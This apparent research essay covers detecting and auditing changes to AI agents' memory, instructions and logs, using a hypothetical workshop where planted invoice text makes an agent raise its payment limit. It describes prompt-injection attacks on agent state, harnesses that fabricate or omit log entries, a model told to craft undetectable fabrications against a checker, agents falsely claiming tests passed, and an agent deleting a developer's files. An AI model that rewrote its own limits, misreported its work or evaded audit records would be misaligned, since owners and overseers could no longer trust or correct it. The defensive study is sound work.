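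*Storage-based Intrusion Detection* (Pennington, Strunk and colleagues, 2003) moved the checks into the file server. Like self-securing storage, the server handles each request on a separate machine, so its rules also catch a change that someone makes and reverses between two Tripwire runs. One rule suits logs better than Tripwire's, because it raises an alert on any write that isn't at the end of the file.

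The researchers' rules would detect fifteen of the eighteen real intrusion tools they examined. The other three changed no stored files. Seven of the eighteen removed evidence from the system's audit log.

The method worked well because the watched files were mostly system programs, which normally change only during an upgrade. Pennington and colleagues expected upgrades to cause most false alarms, and suggested sending alerts to the system that coordinates upgrades. If an alert included a file's new contents, that system could match the change to a planned upgrade and dismiss the alert. Nobody plans an agent's edits to its memory in this way, so there is usually no planned change to match an alert against.

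### How detectors did on agents' files

Chen and colleagues tested several detectors on 55 attack runs and 60 ordinary runs. The ordinary runs included 15 each of coding, knowledge work, computer operations and general assistance. In 35 of the attack runs, planted text led the agent to write malicious content into its own state. In the other 20, the researchers used the agent's account to carry out attacks such as deleting a file or changing its permissions. Each detector gave one verdict per run.

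| Detector | What triggers an alarm | Attacks it could assess | Attacks flagged | Ordinary runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | Any change to a state file | 55 | 52 | 32 of 60 |
| Falco | An operation by the agent's account that matches a rule about state files | 55 | 43 | 21 of 60 |
| STIDE | An unfamiliar sequence of requests to the operating system | 55 | 55 | 58 of 60 |
| UNICORN | An unusual pattern of links between programs and files | 41 | 35 | 35 of 47 |
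| Statistical model for each kind of work | An unusual size or timing of a write | 23 | 20 | 7 of 60 |
| CART | A combination of size, timing and other features of a write | 23 | 15 | 3 of 60 |

AIDE, a file-integrity checker like Tripwire, flagged all 32 ordinary runs that changed the agent's state and none of the 28 that didn't. Its false-alarm rate is therefore the proportion of ordinary sessions that change state, which depends on the agent's job. Across all 236 ordinary sessions that Chen and colleagues recorded, coding sessions changed an average of 0.15 items of state and operations sessions changed 2.09. Marta's agent keeps daily notes, so AIDE would probably raise an alarm every day.

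CART is a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that a program learns from examples. It raised far fewer false alarms, but it could assess only attacks that wrote to a file and left usable data about the size of the change. That excluded 32 of the 55 attacks. CART caught 15 of the other 23, or 27% of all 55.

A simplified version of the statistical model shows how an important edit can escape detectors that rely on size and timing. The model compares each write with earlier writes of the same kind to the same file:

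```
size score = |size change - average size change| / standard deviation
```

It calculates a similar score for the time since the last such write, and raises an alarm if either score is 2 or more. If edits to `AGENTS.md` add 60 bytes on average, with a standard deviation of 40, then changing £500 to £5000, which adds one byte, scores 59/40, or about 1.5, and its size triggers no alarm. A harmless new rule of 160 bytes scores 2.5 and triggers one.

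The exact rates are uncertain. The 60 ordinary runs came from only 20 scenarios, each repeated three times. The 95% interval for the false-alarm rate is 33% to 73% for AIDE and 0% to 13% for CART. Chen and colleagues tested only one agent system, and they chose the four kinds of work for contrast, so the mix does not represent agents in general. The trade-off between catching more attacks and raising fewer false alarms is better supported than any single rate, because it appeared across detectors of very different designs.

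### Tracing who wrote the file

Another approach is to trace a change to the program that made it and the files that program had read. Chen and colleagues took 21 runs in which planted text had changed the agent's state and paired each with a clean run of the same task. In all 42 runs, the operating system's records showed which file had changed and that the agent had written it.

In 13 of the pairs, the researchers could also check whether the later write was linked to a file the agent had read. They found such a link in 12 of the 13 attacked runs and in all 13 clean runs. In the other eight pairs, the text had arrived through a user message or over the network, so there was no file to trace.

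This kind of tracing could still save Marta time by ruling out another program on the office computer as the source of the edit and listing the invoices the agent opened before 15:12. But the agent also opens invoices before many legitimate edits, so opening them does not alone make this edit suspicious.

### How many alarms would be real

How useful a detector is depends heavily on how rare attacks are. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 sessions end with corrupted state. This 1% is an assumption, chosen to make the arithmetic easy, and the experiment did not measure how often attacks happen in practice. With AIDE's rates from the experiment, the expected numbers are:

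```
true alarms:     10 x 52/55  =  about 9
false alarms:   990 x 32/60  =  528
```

Only about one alarm in 57 would be real. Someone who spent two minutes on each alarm would need about 18 hours to find nine corrupted sessions.

If the corrupted sessions were like the 55 attacks in the experiment, CART would raise about 3 true alarms and 50 false ones. About one in 19 of its alarms would be real. This workload is more manageable, but CART would miss seven of the ten corrupted sessions.

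The share of alarms that are real depends heavily on how many sessions are assumed to be corrupted. If one session in 1,000 were corrupted, AIDE would raise about one true alarm and 533 false ones. If 100 in 1,000 were corrupted, it would raise about 95 true alarms and 480 false ones, so about one alarm in six would be real.

At the assumed attack rate of 1%, a detector as sensitive as AIDE would need a false-alarm rate below about 1% for at least half its alarms to be real. A test with 60 ordinary runs is too small to establish such a rate, because a detector that raised no false alarms in 60 independent runs could still plausibly have a true rate as high as 5%. Better use of the same data might help a little. Fitting the statistical model separately to each kind of work cut its false alarms from 10 to 7 and helped it catch one more attack. Larger gains probably require knowing which changes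 someone has approved.

### Why a complete block stops approved updates

Controls that block all writes also lack the information needed to tell an authorised update from an unauthorised change. In write-protection tests by Chen and colleagues, the strongest controls blocked all six ways of changing or removing `MEMORY.md`, but also rejected an update the operator had approved.

These controls decide based on the account, the file and the type of operation. The researchers had the agent's account attempt both an attack and the approved update as the same kind of direct write, so the controls could not distinguish between them.

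A complete block is still useful if there is another way to make approved updates. Marta could make `AGENTS.md` unwritable for the agent and edit it from her own account. She would then have to make every change by hand, including adding any lesson the agent would otherwise have recorded.

### Approved hashes for instruction files

A list of approved hashes records which versions of a file someone has accepted. If Marta had approved only `41d8`, a program could raise an alarm as soon as `7c1e` appeared, without judging whether the edit looked malicious. Like the backups, the list must be somewhere the agent cannot write.

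A program can also check the hash before the agent starts. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026), a design for agents that work across several organisations, compares the hash of an agent's system prompt (its standing instructions) with the approved one and blocks the agent from running if they differ. In its simulation, the check runs only once, when a request first enters the network of organisations, so agents that the request reaches later go unchecked. A similar check on Marta's agent at 07:00 would not detect an edit at 15:12 until the next start.

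The work of renewing approvals depends on how often people change the approved files on purpose. Madatha (2026), in *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents*, studied 6,145 agent configuration files, including instruction files such as `AGENTS.md`, from public GitHub repositories. Of these files, 58% had only one commit, or saved version, in their history. The files averaged about 0.4 commits a month, so someone would have to renew the approval of a typical file every two or three months. Madatha treats these figures as indicative, partly because new files have had little time to change. They would also underestimate the work for an agent like Marta's that may rewrite its own instructions.

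Approving too few files is a less obvious problem. *When the Approved File Is Unchanged* (Hossen, 2026) gives the example of a file that starts a software deployment. A reviewer approves the file, and a program records its hash. The deployment also reads a second file that sets permissions, and someone edits the second file before the deployment runs. The approved file still matches its hash, but the deployment now grants permissions that the reviewer never saw.

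Hossen measured how often this could happen in 5,251 commits from 20 public repositories. The figures below compare three ways of recording an approval.

| What the approval covers | Commits that require a new approval | Relevant commits it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The starting file only | 246 | 296 |
| Every file that the task is set up to read | 542 | 0 |
| The whole repository | All 5,251 | 0 |

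Covering only the starting file would have missed 55% of the relevant commits, all of them ordinary development work. The share missed ranged from 1 of 24 commits for one type of project to 145 of 184 for another. Covering the full set of relevant files requires a new approval for about one commit in ten. These rates come from software repositories and may not hold for agents' instructions and memory.

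The same gap could exist in Marta's workshop. If the limits were in a separate `payments.md` that `AGENTS.md` referred to, checking `AGENTS.md` against its approved hash would not reveal a change to the limits. To cover both files, a program can sort the file names, list each with its hash, and hash the list. If the agent loads every file in a folder, the list should include them all, so that adding a file also changes the final hash.

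Agents don't reliably choose which files belong on the list. Hossen asked two coding agents, Codex CLI and Claude Code, to produce approval records. They calculated the hash correctly in 61 of 62 runs, and in 59 they included every file that Hossen's own audit had found. But the agents chose up to five different sets of files for the same task. Two records for a deployment with Terraform, which sets up cloud services from text files, included no Terraform files, and nothing in the records revealed the omission. Hossen recommends that the checking program calculate the hash itself and take the file list from a source it can verify.

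### A separate approval step for updates

Approved hashes require a procedure for approving new versions. Chen and colleagues suggest a trusted "update broker", a program that stands between the agent and its files, but they did not build one. In Marta's workshop it might work like this:

1. The agent saves its proposed version of `AGENTS.md` in a separate folder.
2. The broker, which runs under another account, compares it with the current version and sends Marta the difference.
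3. Marta approves or rejects the change on her phone.
4. If she approves, the broker replaces the file and adds the new hash to the approved list.

The backup system could then check each new snapshot against that list, much as Pennington and colleagues proposed matching alerts to planned upgrades. It would raise an alarm only for changes that bypassed the broker.

The broker should show Marta the actual change, because an agent misled by planted text may describe its edit misleadingly. It also needs an approval channel that the agent cannot use. If the agent could read and answer approval messages through Marta's email account, it could approve its own edits. The channel must also verify who is answering, because a stranger in the trial by Shapira and colleagues got an agent to delete its files by using the owner's display name.

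The main drawback is interruption. The ordinary sessions that Chen and colleagues recorded changed an average of 0.99 items of state each. If the broker requested approval for every changed item, 1,000 sessions would produce about 990 requests, more than AIDE's 537 alarms at the assumed attack rate. People who receive that many requests may start approving them without reading them. The approval step makes most sense for files where one bad line can do serious damage and legitimate changes are rare.

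Chen and colleagues also suggest an explicit update phase, a set time when the agent may change its state. Marta could allow edits to `AGENTS.md` only between 18:30 and 18:45, which would block the edit at 15:12 and reduce the number of interruptions. But the agent would have to wait until evening to record a useful lesson. A misled agent could also wait and make the harmful edit then, so Marta would still need to read the changes.

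### Different rules for different kinds of state

Chen and colleagues ran AIDE with a single policy for all of the agent's state, so it treated an ordinary diary entry the same as a new approval limit. Separate rules for different kinds of state would avoid many of those alarms. The table gives one possible set of rules for Marta, but nobody has tested the set as a whole.

| State | Rule | Cost to normal work | What could still get through |
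|---|---|---|---|
| `AGENTS.md` and other instructions | Alarm on any version without an approved hash | Marta must review each new version | A harmful edit that Marta approves by mistake |
| `openclaw.json` and other settings | The agent's account cannot write | The agent cannot change a setting when Marta asks it to | A change made from Marta's own account |
| Dated notes | Allow additions to today's file, and raise an alarm if any existing note changes | Correcting an old note causes an alarm | A false note added today |
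| `MEMORY.md` | Allow changes, and have someone read the differences | Reading takes time | A false statement that looks plausible |

A real flaw in Amp, a coding agent made by Sourcegraph, supports the strict rule for settings. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) describes how text planted by an attacker could make the agent edit its own `settings.json`. The edit could add commands to the list that Amp ran automatically, or connect Amp to a server that the attacker controlled. Either change let the attacker run code on the developer's machine. The paper recommends preventing the agent from changing such files.

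The rule for dated notes is adapted from Pennington and colleagues' rule for system logs, where the current file may only grow and older files may not change. It would protect a record of Monday's conversations from an edit on Tuesday. It is weaker against the attack in *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, in which an agent stored an attacker's text in its profile of the user. If the agent saved such text as a new note, it would look like any other addition.

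### Reading the differences

When memory has to stay writable, a person or a model can read what changed. Leshin, Shah and Timmis (2026), in *Tracking the Behavioral Trajectories of Adapting Agents*, tested automated ways of doing this on skill files, which give an agent instructions for particular tasks. They altered 63 public skill files to make the agent either more or less likely to seek sensitive data, producing 68 pairs of old and new text. They then tested whether each method could identify the direction of the change.

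| Method | Direction identified correctly |
|---|---|
| Fixed rules that look for suspicious words | 63.2% |
| Comparison of text embeddings | 91.2% |
| GPT-5.4 reading the edit | 100% |

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, so texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The program calculates an embedding for each of the old and new versions and subtracts one from the other. It then measures how far the result points in a direction it learned from labelled examples of data-seeking edits. The fixed rules did worse partly because a word like "credentials" can appear in an instruction to steal passwords or in a warning to protect them.

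GPT-5.4's perfect score is encouraging, but the task was easier than finding an attack among routine edits. The researchers wrote every altered version to change the agent's interest in sensitive data clearly in one direction. The test included no neutral edits, so it did not measure how often the methods would raise false alarms in everyday use. It also covered only one trait.

Leshin and colleagues also ran the embedding method on an agent they use as an engineering assistant. The highest-scoring edit added remote login and virtual machine setup to a skill. Flagging it was sensible because it gave the agent more access, but the score did not show whether anyone had authorised it.

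The embedding method is fast and always gives the same score for the same edit, which makes frequent checks practical, but someone has to label examples for every trait it measures. Leshin and colleagues suggest using a language model for decisions with serious or irreversible consequences. This may mean sending private memory to another company, and text planted in the edited file could mislead the model.

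A model would probably detect that the new line in `AGENTS.md` raises the approval limit tenfold. To decide whether Marta wanted that, it would also need her instructions to the agent. If it found her message about the oak order, it could compare the exception she allowed with the general rule the agent wrote.

Marta can make that judgement faster than any detector, because she knows what she asked for. With two snapshots a day, reading the changed lines of her instruction files might take a minute. A company with thousands of agent sessions would need to limit human review to a few important files. Its reviewers would also have to look up what each user had requested, preferably in the user's own sent messages rather than the transcript, which the agent's harness usually writes.

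## Can an unaltered log still be false or incomplete?

A log can pass every integrity check even if it omits the edit at 15:12 or contains an invented record of Marta approving it. Dai and colleagues tested both cases by making a harness write false records while it ran.

### False records with valid hashes

The experiment used Aider, an open-source coding agent that saves its conversation with the model in a text file. The researchers altered the function that adds the model's replies to that file. In 14 runs, the harness left out the model's first reply. In another 14, it ended the file with a sentence the model had never produced, saying that the agent had rerun the tests and they had all passed. The hash chain over the harness's record verified in all 28 runs.

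The hash chain worked as designed, but it covered only what the harness wrote. The invented sentence therefore got a valid hash, and the missing reply was never hashed. A signature would not have helped, because the harness would have signed the same false text.

### Tool calls that never reached the record

Records can also be incomplete without anyone tampering with the harness. SWE-agent, another open-source coding agent, rejects some of a model's tool calls, for example when the model sends several at once. It notifies the model but saves neither the calls nor the rejection in its record of the run.

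Dai and colleagues found tool calls missing from unaltered records by comparing the records with their own log of the traffic between harness and model. In 28 runs using OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the model sent 412 tool calls, and 37 of them (9%) were missing from SWE-agent's record. Of these, 21 had arrived several at a time and 14 contained a setting that SWE-agent does not accept. The researchers could not explain the other two. The gaps affected 19 of the 28 runs.

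Someone investigating an agent may want to know about refused calls, even though they change nothing on the computer, because they show what the agent tried to do. If Marta's agent had attempted a payment that the harness refused, a record like SWE-agent's might contain no sign of the attempt.

The researchers found missing or mislabelled entries that could mislead a reader in 33 of 365 unaltered records from five harnesses. Of those 33 records, 31 came from SWE-agent and two came from the other four harnesses.

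A complete and unaltered record can still contain false statements by the agent. In one run, a tool reported only that a test file was unchanged, and the agent's next message claimed that all checks had passed. The record correctly shows that the agent wrote this. METR found that agents sometimes falsify accounts of their work, which is a reason not to treat such a message as evidence that the checks passed.

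### Sixteen frameworks with one writer each

Aider and SWE-agent keep only their own records, which is typical. Dai and colleagues examined the source code of sixteen agent frameworks, including Codex, Gemini CLI, Cline and OpenHands, and found none with a tamper-evident log that an outsider could check against something the running program had not written. Three kept an append-only audit log, but anyone using it would have to trust the program that wrote it.

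Fourteen of the sixteen had a more basic problem, because their session record was not durable or the program rewrote or deleted it in normal operation. A hash chain added to such a record would break during ordinary use.

Language models did most of this audit. Claude Sonnet 5 read each framework's code three times. A model from another company repeated the work and also found no qualifying log. People rechecked a sample of the wider audit, but the sample did not include this property. The audit covered only software with public source code, which excluded Claude Code. OpenClaw was not among the sixteen frameworks either.

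### What a careful reader notices

Dai and colleagues tested whether a careful reader could spot a false record from inconsistencies in the text. They altered copies of 115 records by removing, rewriting or inventing one entry in each. Readers then judged altered and clean copies without seeing the two side by side.

| Reader | Altered records flagged | Clean records flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
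| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| People, by majority of three | 37% | 10% |

Gemini has the highest detection rate, at 85%, but Claude, at 49%, is more useful in practice because it raises fewer false alarms. If 10 of 100 records were false, Claude would flag about five of them along with five clean records at these rates, while Gemini would flag eight or nine along with about 37 clean ones. Gemini's detection rate is high partly because it tends to flag records as altered. For the smallest alterations, it flagged 97% of the altered copies and 83% of the clean ones.

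The researchers had refined their alterations until Claude Sonnet 5 could hardly pick out the altered copy when it saw both, so cruder forgeries should be easier to notice.

Omissions were especially hard to detect. When the researchers showed Claude the Aider records and asked directly whether each was a faithful account, it questioned all 14 with the invented sentence, because the record contained no output from the supposed test run. But it questioned 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply and 5 of the 13 faithful ones, a difference too small to be useful. A missing entry may be harder to notice because nothing in the remaining text contradicts it.

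### A record from outside the harness

A second writer runs outside the harness and keeps its own record of the same events. Dai and colleagues placed second writers at two points that a harness cannot avoid. A proxy passes messages between the harness and the model, and logs every request and reply. Another program logs every process that starts and every file that changes in the environment.

Both logs go into an append-only ledger that the harness cannot alter. Each row contains the hash of the previous one, and a public service timestamps the latest row. The second writer also copies the harness's record as it grows, which exposes later edits. The system still uses hash chains, but applies them to a record the harness did not write.

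A program then compares the two accounts in both directions. If the ledger contains a message that the harness's record lacks, the harness has left something out. If the record contains a message that the ledger lacks, the harness has invented or rewritten something. An invented example from Marta's workshop might look like this:

```
Harness's record                   Ledger                  Result
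read invoice 0417                  read invoice 0417       match
                                   edit AGENTS.md          omission
pay £2,300                         pay £2,300              match
"Marta approved the new limit."                            fabrication
```

The comparison requires text to match exactly, so nobody has to judge what looks suspicious. Each harness stores its record in its own format, so each needs a short set of rules for splitting the record into messages. It may also need exemptions for text that the harness legitimately adds or never sends to the model.

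The comparison found all 28 falsehoods in the Aider experiment. Two further tests were closer to an auditor's situation, because the program had no original to compare each record with.

| Test | Omissions found | Rewrites found | Fabrications found | Total | Clean records flagged as containing false text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New records in five formats | 43 of 44 | 28 of 28 | 38 of 43 | 109 of 115 | 1 of 115 |
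| Later runs in three formats, with all rules fixed first | 29 of 30 | 16 of 17 | 19 of 19 | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |

The false-alarm figure in the first row is too favourable, because the researchers wrote some exemptions after seeing the records. With only the exemptions they had named beforehand, the program flagged 37 of the 115 clean records. Most of these alarms occurred because the last tool output of a run never goes back to the model, so the model-side log has no copy of it.

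The second row is better evidence because the researchers committed the rules and exemptions before the runs. Even so, zero false alarms in 84 independent runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 4%. The check for omissions correctly flagged 15 of those 84 clean records, because tool calls were missing from SWE-agent's records.

The rules were strict enough to raise an alarm. When the researchers compared clean records with the ledger of a different task, the program flagged all 199. They later ran two more harnesses under the same fixed rules and found 52 of 56 alterations, with no false alarms for invented or rewritten text in 56 clean records. Five of those 52 detections depended on a correction to how the scoring program read one harness's database.

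### Attacks on the second writer

A harness that knows the rules might try to evade them. Dai and colleagues gave a language model the rules, the exemptions and the ledger, and asked it to add an undetectable fabrication to each of 100 records. The checking program rejected all 65 attempts that used new text. It accepted the other 35, which copied a genuine sentence from elsewhere in the record, because it checked only that the ledger contained the sentence somewhere.

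A stricter rule, which lets each ledger entry account for only one entry in the record, caught all 50 attempts in the second round. It also flagged 2 of 21 clean records from Cline that the original rule had accepted. Repetition matters because a copied message such as "Marta approved this payment" could make one approval look like two.

A harness can also give the model false information. In another experiment, the researchers modified the harness to change failed test results to passes before they reached either the model or the harness's record. The model-side log and the harness's record then contained the same false result. The environment-side log contained the true result because it had recorded the exit code, which the operating system uses to report whether a program succeeded. There was a failed result to change in 11 of 14 runs. The exit code revealed the change in all 11, with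 no false alarms in 14 runs without tampering.

The program missed a rewrite that changed "failed" to "passed" in the last tool output of a run, because the model never received that output and the environment-side log keeps only exit codes, not printed text. The comparison also ignores the instructions that the harness writes for the model, so it would miss a false entry there.

The second writer is useful only if the harness cannot bypass it or write to its ledger. In the 84 runs with fixed rules, the researchers blocked every network route except the one through the proxy, and gave the harness's log and the outside log separate database accounts. The researchers recorded no successful outside connections.

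The ledger's operator could still rewrite it. For those 84 runs, the researchers retrieved the model provider's copies of all 708 calls, which matched the ledger byte for byte. For the two harnesses they added later, the provider returned only 426 of 584 calls. Those matched too, but an investigator cannot count on the provider having every call.

The delay and storage this method adds are unlikely to rule it out. The proxy typically delayed a call by about a millisecond, and the ledger took up 2.78 times as much space as the records it checked. Better storage could bring the ledger close to the size of the records. The tests covered five coding harnesses and fourteen tasks of at most seven minutes, so they are weak evidence about an assistant that runs for months.

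### Why a seal cannot show that nothing is missing

In the Aider experiment, one hash chain failed to reveal an omission. Zhao and colleagues prove that, under stated assumptions, no combination of hashes, signatures and checkpoints applied to a party's own records can reveal one.

Suppose the workshop's log for Friday lists two payments, both approved by Marta. An auditor wants to check the claim that she approved every payment that day. At least two histories fit the log:

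- The agent made those two payments and no others.
- The agent also made a third payment without approval, and the harness left it out.

The log is the same in both histories, so its hashes, its signature and the accountant's checkpoint are the same too. Any procedure that reads only the log must therefore return the same result for both. Accepting the claim would be wrong for the second history and rejecting it would be wrong for the first, so the only result that is correct for both is that the log cannot settle the claim. A stronger hash function would not help, because it would protect the same two entries.

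The proof assumes that the party being examined writes its own records and can leave things out. It also assumes that the missing action could have happened without changing anyone else's records. This assumption often fails for payments, because the bank keeps a statement. If the statement is complete and lists only two payments, it rules out the second history.

Zhao and colleagues also assume that independent records are accurate, that the party under examination cannot alter them, and that an approval recorded for a signed-in account comes from the account's owner. The last assumption would fail in Marta's workshop if the agent could send messages from her email account.

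The model also assumes that the party never records an action it did not take. The harness in the Aider experiment broke this assumption by inventing an entry. If the party can invent entries as well as omit them, even more histories fit the same log, so sealing the log still doesn't show which one happened. The party's own log can be used to show that an action happened only if the assumption holds.

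Disproving a claim can be much easier than supporting it. One payment with no recorded approval would disprove the claim that Marta approved them all, provided that the record of approvals is complete. Supporting the claim requires evidence that would have revealed any unapproved payment, which might come from the bank's statement or from a gateway that every payment must pass through.

An independent record may reveal an extra action without identifying who took it. Zhao and colleagues give an invented example in which an agent's signed log lists three emails with attachments, but the company's mail gateway shows four. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route the log did not cover, the log may have dropped an entry, or a person may have used the same account. Giving the agent an account that nobody else uses would rule out the last explanation.

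### What a signed log can settle

The view that a signed, tamper-evident log is enough is partly right, because many disputes are about what happened to a record after someone wrote it. Bindschaedler and colleagues describe two organisations that disagree about whether an agent had permission to act. If both accept that the relevant request is in the log, a signed and anchored entry stops either side from changing the request's wording later.

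Much current guidance also focuses on keeping and protecting logs. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers record an agent's inputs, tool calls, outputs and reasoning, and that organisations using agents protect those logs and make tampering evident. An operator could do all of this even if the harness is the only component that writes to the log.

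*Auditable Agents* (2026) ranks records by how well they resist undetected changes, from no protection through append-only and hash-chained records to signed ones. A signature lets an outsider verify a record's integrity without relying on the system that produced it, but the outsider still relies on that system for the record's contents. The paper treats integrity as one of five dimensions, separate from whether the record covers the agent's actions.

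The answers below assume that the log has a recent checkpoint held by someone else.

| Question | Can the signed log answer it? | What else would help |
|---|---|---|
| Has anyone edited, removed or reordered entries since the checkpoint? | Yes | Nothing more |
| Did this entry exist by Tuesday evening? | Yes, if an independent party dated the checkpoint | Nothing more |
| Did the accountant and the insurer receive the same history? | Yes, if they compare checkpoints | Nothing more |
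| Does the workshop's own log contain an unapproved payment? | Yes, if it also records approvals reliably | Marta's sent messages |
| Did the agent make any other payments? | No | The bank's statement |
| Did the tests pass, as the agent reported? | No | The exit code, recorded outside the harness |

Bindschaedler and colleagues state that their system protects the events it records but does not aim to record every event. An action that bypasses the recorder leaves no entry, and a missing event within a batch cannot be detected from the log alone. As with Schneier and Kelsey's logs, entries written after a break-in may also be false. A signed log is therefore most useful when the recorder was working correctly at the time and the concern is that someone changed the record afterwards.

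Numbering the entries can reveal some omissions, depending on who assigns the numbers. If the harness assigns them, it can leave out a payment and give that number to the next entry. *HANSARD* (2026), a proposed design for investigating systems of several agents, has outside witnesses number the events instead. They watch model calls, tool calls, messages between agents, memory writes and task delegation. If event 57 is missing, the gap between 56 and 58 is visible. The design has to assume that nothing important happens on a channel that no witness watches.

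Another approach is to have everyone who deals with the agent keep a signed record. *AUDITA* (2026) traces this idea to PeerReview, a 2007 system for networks of computers. Each computer signs the messages it sends and keeps a tamper-evident log, and witnesses audit these logs. When they detect a fault, they can prove which computer caused it, and a computer that behaved correctly can refute a false accusation. Marta's bank and suppliers would have to sign their messages to the agent and keep their own logs. Few small firms could arrange that, although an ordinary bank statement already provides part of the benefit.

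Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest a way to make the recorder harder to bypass. The program through which the agent calls its tools could run in a protected part of the processor, which would issue a signed statement of the code running there. An outsider could then check that the recording code was the published version. The researchers have not built this, and it would not cover actions the agent could take without that program.

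### What a backup adds to the log

A backup of agent state can serve as a second record of the agent's files. When Marta's backup system reads `AGENTS.md` directly, the snapshot does not depend on what the harness wrote about the file. Comparing the snapshots with the harness's log can therefore reveal changes that the log omits, as well as logged changes that do not appear in the snapshots.

| `AGENTS.md` in the two snapshots | Harness's log | Possible explanations |
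|---|---|---|
| Different | Contains a matching edit | The edit happened as recorded |
| Different | Contains no edit | The harness left out the edit, or another program made it |
| The same | Contains an edit | The entry is false, or something reversed the edit before the second snapshot |
| The same | Contains no edit | Nothing changed, or the log missed an edit that something later reversed |

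Tuesday's two snapshots differ, so if the harness's log contains no edit to `AGENTS.md` that day, Marta knows the log doesn't record everything that happened to the file. She doesn't yet know whether the harness dropped an entry or another program changed the file, but she has a reason to look beyond the log.

This comparison may not match the second writer's detection rates. Dai and colleagues logged file changes, but their automatic check for omissions compared only the messages and tool data passing between the harness and the model.

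The two-histories argument also applies to snapshots. They miss any change that is made and reversed between them, so two snapshots that both record a £500 limit cannot show that the limit stayed at £500 all day. A complete record of file writes, kept by the operating system or the storage layer, could show this.

The snapshot is an independent check on the log only if the harness does not control how the backup system makes it. Otherwise a false log and a doctored snapshot could agree, and storing both off-host would not make either more reliable. Copying the disk from outside the agent's virtual machine avoids this problem.

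Even an independent copy shows only what the files contained, not the actions that changed them. It contains the new approval limit, but not the command that wrote it, the invoice the agent read beforehand or the payment that followed. Marta needs other records for those, such as the operating system's command log, the mail provider's copy of the invoice and the bank's statement.

A log of requests to the model and its replies could connect some of these records. If the invoice contained planted text, the request containing that text should appear in the log before the reply with the instruction to make the edit. This would show that the agent had received the text before it changed the limit, but it would not prove that the text caused the change, because the same request may also have contained Marta's message about the oak order.

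## Which changes in behaviour leave the backed-up files unchanged?

Suppose Marta restores the £500 limit on Wednesday, and on Friday the agent pays an £800 invoice without asking her. The snapshots since Wednesday show no new changes to its instructions or settings, and only a few delivery dates added to its memory. The table lists other possible explanations for the payment. A proxy, in the table, is a second writer between the harness and the model.

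| Possible cause | Useful record | Who can keep it |
|---|---|---|
| A different model behind the same service | The model name in every reply | The harness or a proxy, but only the provider knows whether the name is true |
| New weights under the same name | A hash of the weights | The provider, or an operator who runs the model |
| New settings or instructions in the harness | The harness's version and its full requests to the model | The operator or a proxy |
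| Changed tools or tool descriptions | The descriptions sent to the model, and each tool's version | The harness or a proxy for descriptions, the tool's supplier for its code |
| Text held only in the current session | The full conversation | The harness or a proxy |
| Documents fetched from elsewhere | A copy of what the agent received, with the time | The harness or a proxy |
| Random variation | The results of repeated runs | Anyone who can repeat the task |

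### One name for several models

An agent's configuration usually names its model, so a backup saves the name but not the model itself. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) distinguishes two ways the service behind a name can change. In version drift, the provider keeps the same model but delivers it differently, for example with new safety filters or default settings. In product drift, the provider replaces or removes the model. In both cases, the customer keeps using the same name, and the reply does not reveal the change.

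*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) found that DeepSeek kept the name `deepseek-chat` through ten documented releases in nineteen months. All nine companies in the study, each of which sells access to its own models, offered dated or otherwise versioned names. These are safer in an agent's configuration than a general name that moves to each new release. But no company gave outsiders a way to check that the model answering a request was the one described in its safety documents, and the model name in a reply is the provider's own statement. One rater scored the companies from public information, so the study would not have counted checks that a company offers privately.

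Hashes offer a better way to identify a model. The hosting company Replicate identifies each version by a hash of its contents, which customers can record and compare later. An operator who runs an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) can hash the weights directly, just as a backup program hashes `AGENTS.md`.

Customers of other services can check the replies for signs that the provider has substituted a different model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) treats this as a statistical test of whether the replies fit the advertised model. *API-TAIL* (2026) proposes a test that needs only the returned text from the provider, but the auditor must also have the advertised model's weights, which rules out closed models. An honest provider can fail such a test because its default instructions or temperature (a setting for how randomly the model picks words) also affect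 the replies.

### A reversal in two months

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) compares the behaviour of the service behind one API name, `gpt-5-chat-latest`, at two dates. In early October 2025, the researchers ran conversations that opened with 14 prompts about subjects such as conspiracy theories, mania and pseudo-science. Another language model played the user for 20 turns, and GPT-5 graded every reply for four positive behaviours, such as pushing back, and four negative ones, such as reinforcing a delusion. The researchers compared the results with those that an existing benchmark, SpiralBench, had obtained in mid-August from the same prompts and API name.

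In August, negative behaviour was about ten times as common as positive behaviour. In October, positive behaviour was more common by a similar factor. The same comparison for `chatgpt-4o-latest` showed little change, which makes it less likely that a difference in procedure caused the reversal. However, 14 conversations is a small sample, and the study could not establish what OpenAI had changed. A name ending in "latest" does not guarantee a fixed model, and an agent configured to use it would have had the same line in its settings in both months.

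### A model switch before a deletion

In August 2026, a coding agent deleted developer Sebastien Guillemot's home directory after the service reportedly moved his session to older models. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* reports that he had asked Claude Fable for a script to clean up temporary files left by his agents. Fable then began a safety review of its own work. Dagens PS's *AI-assistenten skulle städa datorn*, a Swedish report based on Guillemot's posts on X, adds that the review set off a safety classifier twice. The service switched first to Opus 5 and then to the older Opus 4.8.

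Opus 4.8 tested whether the deletion tool would refuse to delete the home directory. According to Tom's Hardware, the check correctly identified the directory as dangerous, but the clean-up step after the test used the same variable name and deleted the directory. Guillemot lost 700 GB, including about a week's work, and recovered most of it from Git, session logs and other sources.

Tom's Hardware infers that the switch probably contributed, because Fable performs better on coding tasks and might have noticed the reused name. Neither report describes anyone giving Fable the same test, and one deletion cannot show how often either model would make that mistake.

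Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that this switching is on by default in the company's apps, including Claude Code. The user sees a notice, and a label on the reply names the model that wrote it. The safety checks cover everything the model reads, including memory, files and web results, so text that the user never typed can trigger a switch. The conversation then stays on the replacement model until the user switches back. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, Opus 5 can similarly pass flagged cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8.

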